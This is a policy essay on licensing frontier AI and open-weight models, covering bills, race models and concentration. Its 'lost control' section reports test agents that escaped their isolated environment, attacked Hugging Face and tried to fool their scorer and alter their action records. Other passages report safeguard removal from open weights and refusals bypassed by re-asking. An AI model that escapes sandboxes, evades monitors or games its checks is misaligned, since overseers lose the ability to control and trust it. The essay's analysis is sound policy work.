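A law can stop open-weight releases without mentioning them. For example, it could allow developers to publish a model only if they can recall every copy, which no open-weight developer can do. This has the same effect as banning publication of the weights, although legislators may not have intended it. A law that requires safety tests costing $20 million before publication is different, because a developer with enough money can comply.

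Expensive licence conditions, such as the tests, favour large developers over small ones, and a subsidy would help a small developer pay for them. But no developer, not even Meta, could recall a file from someone else's computer, so a condition that requires this favours closed developers over open ones of any size.

Whether an open-weight developer can comply with a licence condition can depend on the exact wording. The developer could not prevent misuse of every copy, but it could shut down the copies it controls or take reasonable steps against misuse. Even then, it might not know in advance what a court would consider reasonable.

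California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was apparently neutral, but Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma conclude in *Untangling AI Openness* that open-weight frontier models could not have satisfied its monitoring and other post-release obligations. They contrast this with the treatment of ordinary open-source software. Governments restricted a few kinds of program, such as strong encryption, but never came close to outlawing open-source software as such.

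### Open weights in American bills

According to AI Frontiers, under a bipartisan congressional framework from 2024, only "frontier models with low risk" could "be licensed for open-source deployment". Officials would have decided which models were low-risk.

S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill of December 2024, would have created a review office in the Commerce Department and treated open publication as one way of deploying a model. Before deploying a model above 10^26 operations, a developer would have had to run an official evaluation and submit the results. The office could then have started a review of up to 90 days and prohibited release if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have faced up to ten years in prison.

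The review would have been harder for an open developer to pass than for a closed one, although the bill didn't ban open weights. A closed developer could have pointed to its monitoring and its power to suspend accounts, while an open one would have had to rely on safeguards that still work after the weights are published, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

Developers would also have had to follow cybersecurity standards for safeguarding model weights. The sponsors presumably meant this to prevent theft before release, since their definition of deployment included open publication, but the bill didn't explain how a developer could both safeguard weights and publish them.

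The bill defined a developer to include anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose. Suppose Meta published a model above the threshold with official clearance, and a three-person company spent $500 adapting it to answer questions about tax. On a literal reading, the company would have needed to run the official evaluation before offering its version to customers. The high threshold would have protected start-ups that trained small models from scratch, but not those that adapted large ones.

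The bill also didn't expressly require developers to wait for a review to finish, though later regulations might have done so. If officials prohibited a model on day 90, a closed developer that had released it early could have switched it off, but the order would have achieved very little against weights that were already published.

AI Frontiers warns that such proposals would criminalise uploading open models, and even downloading them. S. 5616 could have punished an upload, but it placed no duties on people who only downloaded and ran a model. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill to separate American and Chinese AI went further. It would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, which critics thought would include downloading DeepSeek's weights.

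Senators have since returned to the idea of federal approval. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Its effect on open-weight developers would depend largely on whether they could meet that duty without controlling copies of their models.

### The European exemption

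The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models but doesn't require a licence for those models. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence is exempt from preparing some of the technical documents that closed developers must prepare for regulators and business customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

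This exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. An open-weight developer can pay for an evaluation, but it will learn of many incidents only if somebody tells it. The Commission can also request a recall, but the developer could recall only the copies it controls.

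Many capable open-weight models fall below these thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is 58% of the European threshold and less than 6% of the one in S. 5616. That much compute would cost about $8 million at the chip rental price assumed earlier. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index in January 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 five months earlier. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train, although it calls that estimate speculative.

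A high threshold spares most open-weight developers the cost of a licence, but it may also miss the models that worry security officials. A lower threshold would require developers with small budgets to get a licence.

### Why "open" and "closed" are too coarse

Nobel and colleagues argue that policymakers make bans more likely when they treat openness as a yes-or-no choice. The researchers divide an AI system into eight parts: compute, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions to the model), operational controls and records, applications, and the people who build and run it. Each part can be more or less open. Mistral, for example, published the weights of its Mistral 7B model but kept its training data secret.

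Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is another example. Anyone can download its weights, but TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that certain companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot. The licence also requires larger products built on the model to display its branding. These conditions would probably disqualify it from the European exemption for free and open-source models, even though its weights are as impossible to recall as those of a model released without conditions.

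Separating the parts also helps show who could meet a particular licence condition. If someone uses Kimi K3 through an independent cloud company, that company can monitor them but Moonshot can't. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, so most people would have to rent computers to run it. A rule for cloud companies could therefore reach many users of a very large open model, though it would miss organisations with their own chips and anyone using a smaller model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly thinks export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

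### The security case against open release

In May 2026, the Financial Times and the security company Alice removed the safeguards from open-weight models within minutes in tests. This is good evidence that refusal training offers little protection once someone has the weights. It doesn't show how much harm the altered models could do, which depends on their capabilities.

AISI measured one dangerous ability, hacking, by giving two leading Chinese models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

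In a harder test, the models had to attack a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

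The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and probably underestimated them slightly. The models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got round this by asking again a few times.

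The lag gives defenders some time to prepare. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the usual lag held, open-weight models would catch up with those two between August and November, though AISI warned that its results don't predict this. The first evidence after its study was reassuring. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed well below the newest frontier models. (CAISI is the American government's testing centre.) However, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and helped with attacks without refusing.

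A licence that delayed open releases could lengthen this preparation time. AI Frontiers mentions researchers who favour a deliberate gap between closed and open releases, which they call "precautionary friction". Some companies already leave such a gap voluntarily. For example, OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss model in August 2025, two days before the more capable GPT-5, which it kept closed.

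### The case for openness

Outsiders who have a model's weights can study it without the developer's permission. AISI does safety research that depends on this access. A hospital can also run an open model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building. The developer can't later change or withdraw the hospital's copy. But even with the weights, researchers still have no reliable way to prove that a model contains no hidden malicious instructions.

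Defenders sometimes need a model that will discuss cyberattacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own servers. The model was useful for this work because of its weak safeguards, which also make open models useful to hackers.

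Open models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time in AISI's tests, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, making DeepSeek about 45 times cheaper. GLM-5.2 was only about two and a half times cheaper than Opus 4.6. Prices are low partly because any cloud company with enough chips can offer an open-weight model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it.

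Open-weight releases let a small firm start from a model it could not afford to train. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Airbnb told congressional investigators closed models gave it "limited flexibility". If licensing stopped open-weight releases, small firms would have to rent models from approved developers, which might also be their competitors.

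How much they would lose depends on how good open models are. Epoch AI found that open models lag by four months on average, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

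These figures may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch AI's figure, the real lag would be nearly eight months. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that don't always run them at full quality. Even a model eight months behind could be good enough for a business that wants to answer customers' questions cheaply.

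### Marginal risk

An open-weight model can help criminals, but so can search engines, textbooks and older models. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm after release − expected harm without it

Suppose 1,000 groups attempt a certain kind of cyberattack each year and 20 succeed with existing tools. Company A then publishes a model, and 50 succeed. The model's marginal risk is the 30 extra successful attacks a year. If Company B later publishes an equally capable model and the number stays at 50, refusing permission for the second release would have prevented no attacks.

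S. 5616 contained a version of this test. Officials would have measured how far a model raised the danger above the bill's baseline, which was what a person could do without a covered frontier model. If A's model was above the 10^26 threshold, the baseline would have excluded it, even if a million people had downloaded it. Officials would therefore have compared B's model with the original 20 attacks and blamed it for all 30 extra ones.

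A regulator could also make the opposite mistake, looking only at the latest increase in harm and missing the total. If ten developers each published a slightly better model, and each release added five successful attacks, every application would look fairly harmless by itself, but together the releases would double the number of attacks from 50 to 100.

The choice of comparison also matters when a closed model already has the same ability. Criminals may know that Mythos can find software flaws, but they can't freely use it. Publishing an equally capable model without reliable safeguards could therefore add a lot of harm, even though the ability wouldn't be new.

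In August 2025, AI Frontiers argued that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages, and that there was little evidence that open models had materially increased catastrophic risk. This was a reasonable objection to a broad licence at the time, but it came before the jumps in capability that AISI saw in April 2026. AISI's tests don't settle the question either, because they measured what models could do in simulations, not how many more attacks succeeded.

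### Foreign supply

An American licence would do little about models that foreign developers have already published. S. 5616 would have applied to foreign developers too, but an American court can't easily punish a company in Beijing. The Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, and China's register covers public services rather than the publication of weights.

Chinese models are already popular in the United States and elsewhere. The figures in the table come from Hugging Face and from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models and measures their use in tokens, which are small pieces of text.

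| Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Chinese open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter | 1.2% |
| 2025 | The same share at its peaks | Nearly 30% |
| February 2025 to February 2026 | Share of downloads on Hugging Face | 41% Chinese, 36.5% American |
| April 2026 | Chinese developers' share of weekly tokens on OpenRouter | More than 45% |
| August 2026 | Open-weight share of American token requests on OpenRouter | 60%, mostly for Chinese models |

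The last figure comes from Uren and the others from the Manhattan Institute. The figures measure different things, so they don't form a single trend. OpenRouter may also attract customers looking for low prices, which would make its figures a poor guide to the whole market. But it doesn't count people who run models on their own computers, which is an important use of open weights.

If licensing stopped American companies from publishing models, many of these customers could download Chinese ones. The licence would then protect approved closed developers much less than it seemed to, and might mostly help Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It could still improve safety if an American developer would otherwise have published the world's most capable open model, because no foreign model could immediately replace it.

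Approved American developers would gain more if the government also kept Chinese models out of the market. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Such a ban is practical because the government can check its own contractors. A ban on all private use would be far harder to enforce, and companies such as Airbnb would be more likely to obey it than criminals.

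There are some security reasons for caution about Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute cites a test by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned a politically sensitive topic such as Tibet. But the institute acknowledges that no public evidence shows that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in a model. Uren considers the House report vague about specific risks, and points out that DoorDash, one of the companies the report examined, already treats a model's output as untrustworthy.

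Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that, by mid-October, the United States had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a gentler approach that Congress was considering, a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

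### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, wants to reward American developers for publishing models. The leading developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which can punish competitors for working together, so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The institute would require any developer that used this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

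American companies publish models irregularly, so a start-up that builds on one can't be sure that a better version will follow. A release schedule would address this problem. An open-weight developer can also meet a requirement to evaluate a model before release, but not a duty to recall every copy.

The institute accepts that few models would be suitable, because they must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. If the best open-weight models trail the frontier by four months, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, an American company would have to publish a model less than about four months behind to beat them. It would be giving away a model that it could still sell, and rivals could study and adapt the weights directly. Companies might decide that the antitrust protection wasn't worth that.

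The bargain could also harm some of the small developers that openness is supposed to help. A start-up that builds tax software would gain a free model, but one whose business is training and publishing models would have to compete with free releases from the industry's largest companies. The safe harbour would also give those companies legal protection for working together, so it would need to stop them from using security meetings to discuss prices or shut out competitors.

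## Whether fewer, approved developers make AI safer

Supporters of licensing accept some loss of competition because they expect fewer accidents. They think an authority can stop careless projects before anyone gets hurt, and that its inspectors can watch five companies more closely than 500. They also expect companies with few competitors to have less reason to skip safety work.

Some evidence from other fields suggests that licensing improves quality. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of health professions in which services improved after governments began to require licences. It also cites evidence that stricter requirements bring diminishing gains. If AI followed the same pattern, a basic check that caught the most careless developers would provide much of the benefit.

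The claim about competitors is less obvious, since competition usually improves products. It rests mostly on formal models of a race.

### Why more teams can mean more danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model works as follows:

1. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ.
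2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins the race.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

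Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

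s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 1/5, and the risk is 80%. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with an enmity of 1.

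| What each team knows | Maximum capability (μ) | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 10 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 10 | 9.7% | 22% |

When μ is 10, skill matters much more than cutting corners, so the risks are lower. In one row of the table, five teams are safer than two. If teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

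Knowing more about rivals can also be dangerous. In the model, with two teams and μ at 10, the risk rises from 1.3% to 9.7% when each team can see the other's capability, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions. A licensing authority would collect this sort of information. It therefore has a reason to keep developers' test results from their competitors, although outsiders would then find it harder to check the authority's decisions.

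In the formula above, halving enmity (e) has the same effect as halving the number of teams (n). Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries, which need not put any developer out of business. But developers worry that working with competitors would attract the attention of antitrust regulators, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

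In the model, a safety standard can reduce risk more than excluding teams does, but it protects people only if it binds every team that could plausibly win. If an authority held all five teams to a safety level of 0.8, the risk would be 20%, compared with 50% for two teams with no standard. If four teams obeyed and a fifth took no precautions, the fifth would win about 93% of the time when μ is 1, and each of its wins would be a disaster.

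All of this assumes a single race with one winner, in which making a model safer always slows its developer down. In practice, developers release one model after another, and customers may pay more for a reliable one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can keep competition from reducing safety.

### Fewer racers or a common speed limit?

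*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a later, more detailed economic model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks.) When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, every firm keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because dropping out wouldn't protect it from a disaster caused by a rival.

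This gives large developers a reason to support licensing even if they don't want to shut anyone out. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may want common rules because these relieve the pressure to match their rivals' risks. In the model, when there are few firms, giving each one more resources can also improve safety, because it can then pursue both speed and precautions. A government that licensed only a few developers and also rationed their compute could therefore undo part of the safety benefit.

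In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) compares reducing the number of developers with imposing a rule that slows them all down. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Arrangement | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
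| Four or five developers racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers under a common limit on research | 69 months | 6% |

Removing one of the three developers lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common limit lowers it by 69 points and keeps all three in business. Gan also tried requiring each developer to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%. This reduced the risk from 75% to 54%, about as much as removing a developer, but the developers partly offset the gain by racing harder.

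Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, and adjusted the model until it produced them for three racing developers, so these figures aren't forecasts. The ranking is more useful than the percentages, though it also depends on his assumption that a month of delay allows a good deal of safety research.

One of his results is awkward for supporters of licensing. If every developer immediately published all its discoveries, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common limit. In practice, developers publish late and only in part, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, so current open-weight releases would have a much weaker effect.

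There is also a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and responded to their opponent's most recent move. If executives behave similarly, two licensed developers whose progress is only a few weeks apart might still lead each other to take risks. But running a company that could be sued is very different from playing a game.

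Competition can make firms more cautious. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may hold back its product so that a rival has to discover the dangers first. They find that a race to release too early is more likely when being first brings a large advantage, and when the firms' systems are so similar that they tend to be safe or unsafe together.

### Concentrated power and shared faults

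If only a few companies controlled the most capable AI, their executives, or a government that controlled the companies, could misuse it on a scale nobody else could match. Critics of licensing therefore count concentrated power as a safety risk as well as an economic one. A licensing authority can also threaten to withdraw a licence for reasons unrelated to safety. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on using its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, suggests what that pressure might look like.

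The market for AI models seems less concentrated today than the attention paid to a few companies suggests. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, finds that the largest supplier on OpenRouter had only 19% of usage. The concentration index, which is the sum of squared market shares, was about 1,150. If licensing left three equal suppliers, the index would be 3,333. Cloud computing is already more concentrated, with three companies holding 63% of the market.

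Licence holders may also use their power to weaken the conditions of their licences. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, writes for Brookings that broadcasting licences were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but that the industry gradually persuaded officials to weaken or drop those expectations. Licensed AI developers could do the same to safety conditions. A supporter of licensing might answer that training costs already concentrate frontier AI in a few companies, and that a licence at least gives the public some say over them.

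Concentration also changes how far a fault spreads. Suppose 10,000 hospitals rely on AI, and attackers have a 2% chance each year of finding a serious flaw in any given model. If all the hospitals use one model, an attack affects all 10,000 about once in 50 years. If they are divided equally among five unrelated models, an attack happens about once a decade but usually affects only 2,000. An average of 200 hospitals are affected per year in both cases, but they could send patients to unaffected hospitals only if there is more than one model.

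If licensing halved the chance of a flaw, the single model would affect only 100 hospitals a year on average, though each of its rare failures would still affect every hospital. Five brands may also offer less protection than they seem to. Choi and colleagues point out that AI systems increasingly use the same methods and derive from the same few models, so they can share faults. But a developer can repair a widely used closed model for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with its new classifier for Fable 5.

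Outsiders find many of the faults in AI models, and Guha and colleagues worry that licensing would make it harder for users to expose them. Licensing would hinder some kinds of test more than others. Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards without having its weights, but researchers who want to examine a model's internal workings need the weights or the developer's permission.

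### Can a licence stop the people it is meant to stop?

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that malicious developers would train models without a licence. Officials would have to monitor data centres to catch them, and do so more intrusively every year as training got cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system of a given quality fell by a factor of 44. Training Falcon, one of the best open language models when they wrote, took 384 chips and two months, and they estimated that it cost less than $1 million. They thought a licence for only the largest models would delay the problem by a few years at most.

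The best reply is that even a few years could be very valuable. Matching an old model gets cheaper, but new abilities still tend to appear first at companies that can spend $100 million or more on training, so checking those companies gives everyone else time to prepare. The November 2026 rule on remote access already provides some of the monitoring by requiring foreign data centres to find out who is renting large amounts of computing power.

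But the time gained could be much shorter than a few years. If developers may still publish their weights, anyone can get an open model that hacks as well as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a licence can't keep an ability rare for long. Their argument is weaker against a licence meant only to check new abilities when they first appear.

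Wheeler, also writing for Brookings, objects that AI models aren't scarce. Governments license radio stations partly because frequencies are limited and two stations on the same one interfere with each other. But anyone can copy a free AI model without using anything up. Even with licensing, pirate stations still broadcast. While Wheeler was at the FCC, it shut down one in a Brooklyn attic that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter. He expects "pirate AI" to be just as easy to set up.

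But governments also require licences for reasons other than scarcity. They license surgeons because untrained ones are dangerous, and Wheeler himself mentions a 1552 law that required English alehouses to have licences to prevent disorder. Radio licensing remains useful despite pirate stations, since most of them are weak and local. Similarly, a small model on a laptop may be much less dangerous than a frontier one.

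The comparison with pirate radio makes AI licensing look harder to enforce than Wheeler suggests. A pirate station has to broadcast, which lets FCC vans track it down, but a person can run a downloaded model without sending out any signal. Wheeler would rather have a new agency set standards for the effects of all AI. These standards would cover small developers that a licence for frontier models misses, but the agency would still have trouble enforcing them against an anonymous user with a downloaded model.

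### When approved developers lost control of their models

The companies most likely to get licences had serious accidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could really do. The tests ran in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

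TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that researchers had set AI agents, which are models that work by themselves, roughly 200 impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. They also looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer and alter the records of what they had done. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been breaking into one system after another for two months before anyone realised.

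Anthropic's three break-ins happened when Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside companies. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a test setup mistake gave the model internet access. MeriTalk (2026) reports both cases.

These accidents are good evidence that size, money and an expert safety team don't prevent failure. A licensing system that checked only for those things would have approved all three companies.

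These incidents don't show that unlicensed developers would do better. Large developers test more capable models, and probably test them far more often. Suppose a large company runs 10,000 hacking tests and three models escape. An equally careless small company that runs 100 tests would have a 97% chance of having no escapes. If a model did escape, the company might not notice, or might keep quiet about it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who wants mandatory reporting, told The Indian Express that he couldn't be sure the OpenAI breach was unprecedented, because companies don't have to report such incidents.

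The accidents also don't show that licence conditions would have failed, because there weren't any. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, complained that a corner shop needs permits to sell a hot sandwich while OpenAI could run thousands of agents with "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing". OpenAI believes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If the company's own assessment is right, a rule that kept this monitoring on during internal tests might have stopped the attack early.

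### Can a regulator tell whether a model is safe?

A licensing authority needs a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones. Guha and colleagues compare such a test with crash tests for cars, which work because engineers know how people drive and how they crash. But the same general-purpose model may write tax advice, diagnose a rash and control a web browser, and its developer can't list every use in advance.

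Developers also update their models often. An authority has to decide which updates need a new licence, and even a small one can alter a model's behaviour or open a new weakness. The FDA, which had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, has begun to let manufacturers agree on a plan for limited updates in advance. But those devices have narrow purposes, such as reading one kind of scan, so Guha and colleagues doubt that the same process would suit frontier models.

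The authority would also need people who understand the technology, and AI companies can usually pay them more. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* says that setting up an agency and its standards would take months, if not years. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until a new agency was running and had written its rules, so the pause could last that long.

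The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how difficult the work can be. OpenAI let in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety. They had six days in its offices to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so they used AI models to help. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that these models were "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them. The researchers did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day.

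OpenAI also limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack. This mostly excluded the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought was arguably more important. A licensing authority could solve this part of the problem by demanding records as a condition of the licence, though it would still have to make sense of them.

Even a fairly unreliable test can be useful, though it also blocks some safe models. Suppose 10 of every 200 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also fails 10% of the safe ones. The authority would refuse eight dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and approve two dangerous ones. The share of dangerous models on the market would fall from 5% to about 1%, but most of the refused models would be safe. If larger companies could afford a second attempt and smaller ones couldn't, the errors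 would also reduce competition.

Regulators can check specific capabilities and safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute can already measure whether a model completes a simulated attack on a network, and an inspector can check whether a test computer is disconnected from the internet and whether someone reads the alerts. But nobody can yet certify that a general-purpose model will be safe in every use, so a licence that claimed to do so would give the public false confidence.

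### Adding up the risk

A licence is worth having for safety only if it lowers the total:

total risk = risk from approved developers + risk from everyone else

"Everyone else" includes small domestic developers, foreign ones, and people who train or modify models in secret. The table uses invented numbers for the serious accidents each group might cause in a century. In the first row, "approved developers" means the companies that would get licences if licensing existed.

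| Regime | Approved developers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licensing | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Strict conditions, little evasion | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Strict conditions, much work moves abroad or into hiding | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Weak conditions, little evasion | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Weak conditions, much work moves abroad or into hiding | 6 | 9 | 15 |

In the third row, the approved developers are twice as safe, but the public is no better off. A regulator that measured only its licence holders would consider that a success. The table also leaves out the size of each accident, which could grow if everyone relied on the same few models.

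An American licence would do little to reduce the risk from developers in other countries. *Artificial Intelligence* counted 164 frontier models released in 2025, of which Chinese organisations produced 79 and American ones 68. Shutting out small American developers would not affect the Chinese models.

Licensing could do more about the risks from approved developers, because they have the most capable models and officials know where to find them. Judging by the race models, having fewer competitors would help somewhat even if the licence conditions were weak, provided that the excluded teams actually stopped. But in Gan's model two developers still face a 53% chance of catastrophe, and in July the danger came from inside a company that any authority would probably have approved. Most of the safety benefit would therefore have to come from requirements on licence holders, such as isolating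 their tests and keeping the monitoring on, rather than from excluding other developers.

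## How the design of the rules widens or narrows the advantage

If most of the safety benefit comes from requirements on licence holders, legislators can try to keep those requirements and remove other barriers to newcomers. Two bills from 2026 take nearly opposite approaches. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop advanced AI development until a new agency was ready to review it. The FRONTIER Act would let developers continue without permission, make the largest ones pay for audits, and allow the government to intervene when a model became an imminent danger.

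### A pause until a new agency is ready

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) in September 2026, after AI models had broken into several companies. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, Casar complained that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". The sponsors also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind.

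Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to meet the first standard. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists further criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured computer systems without authorisation. If any one of these criteria were enough, the ban might cover existing models, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

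The bill would also pause advanced AI development, with no fixed end date, until a new cabinet-level agency had written its rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The agency would then monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The bill amounts to licensing, since developers could not go ahead until the review process existed. The agency would still have to work out what an applicant must show and how long a decision may take.

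People who broke or evaded the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. The threat of dissolution would deter Google at least as much as a start-up, because Google would lose its search business along with its AI models.

During the pause, a current leader would have to stop building more powerful models, but it could presumably keep selling its existing ones unless they counted as superintelligence. No American rival could lawfully overtake it with a larger model, but Chinese rivals could, and they have trailed by only about seven months on average. The sponsors propose to address this by seeking international agreements and using export controls, but these could take longer to arrange than Chinese rivals need to catch up.

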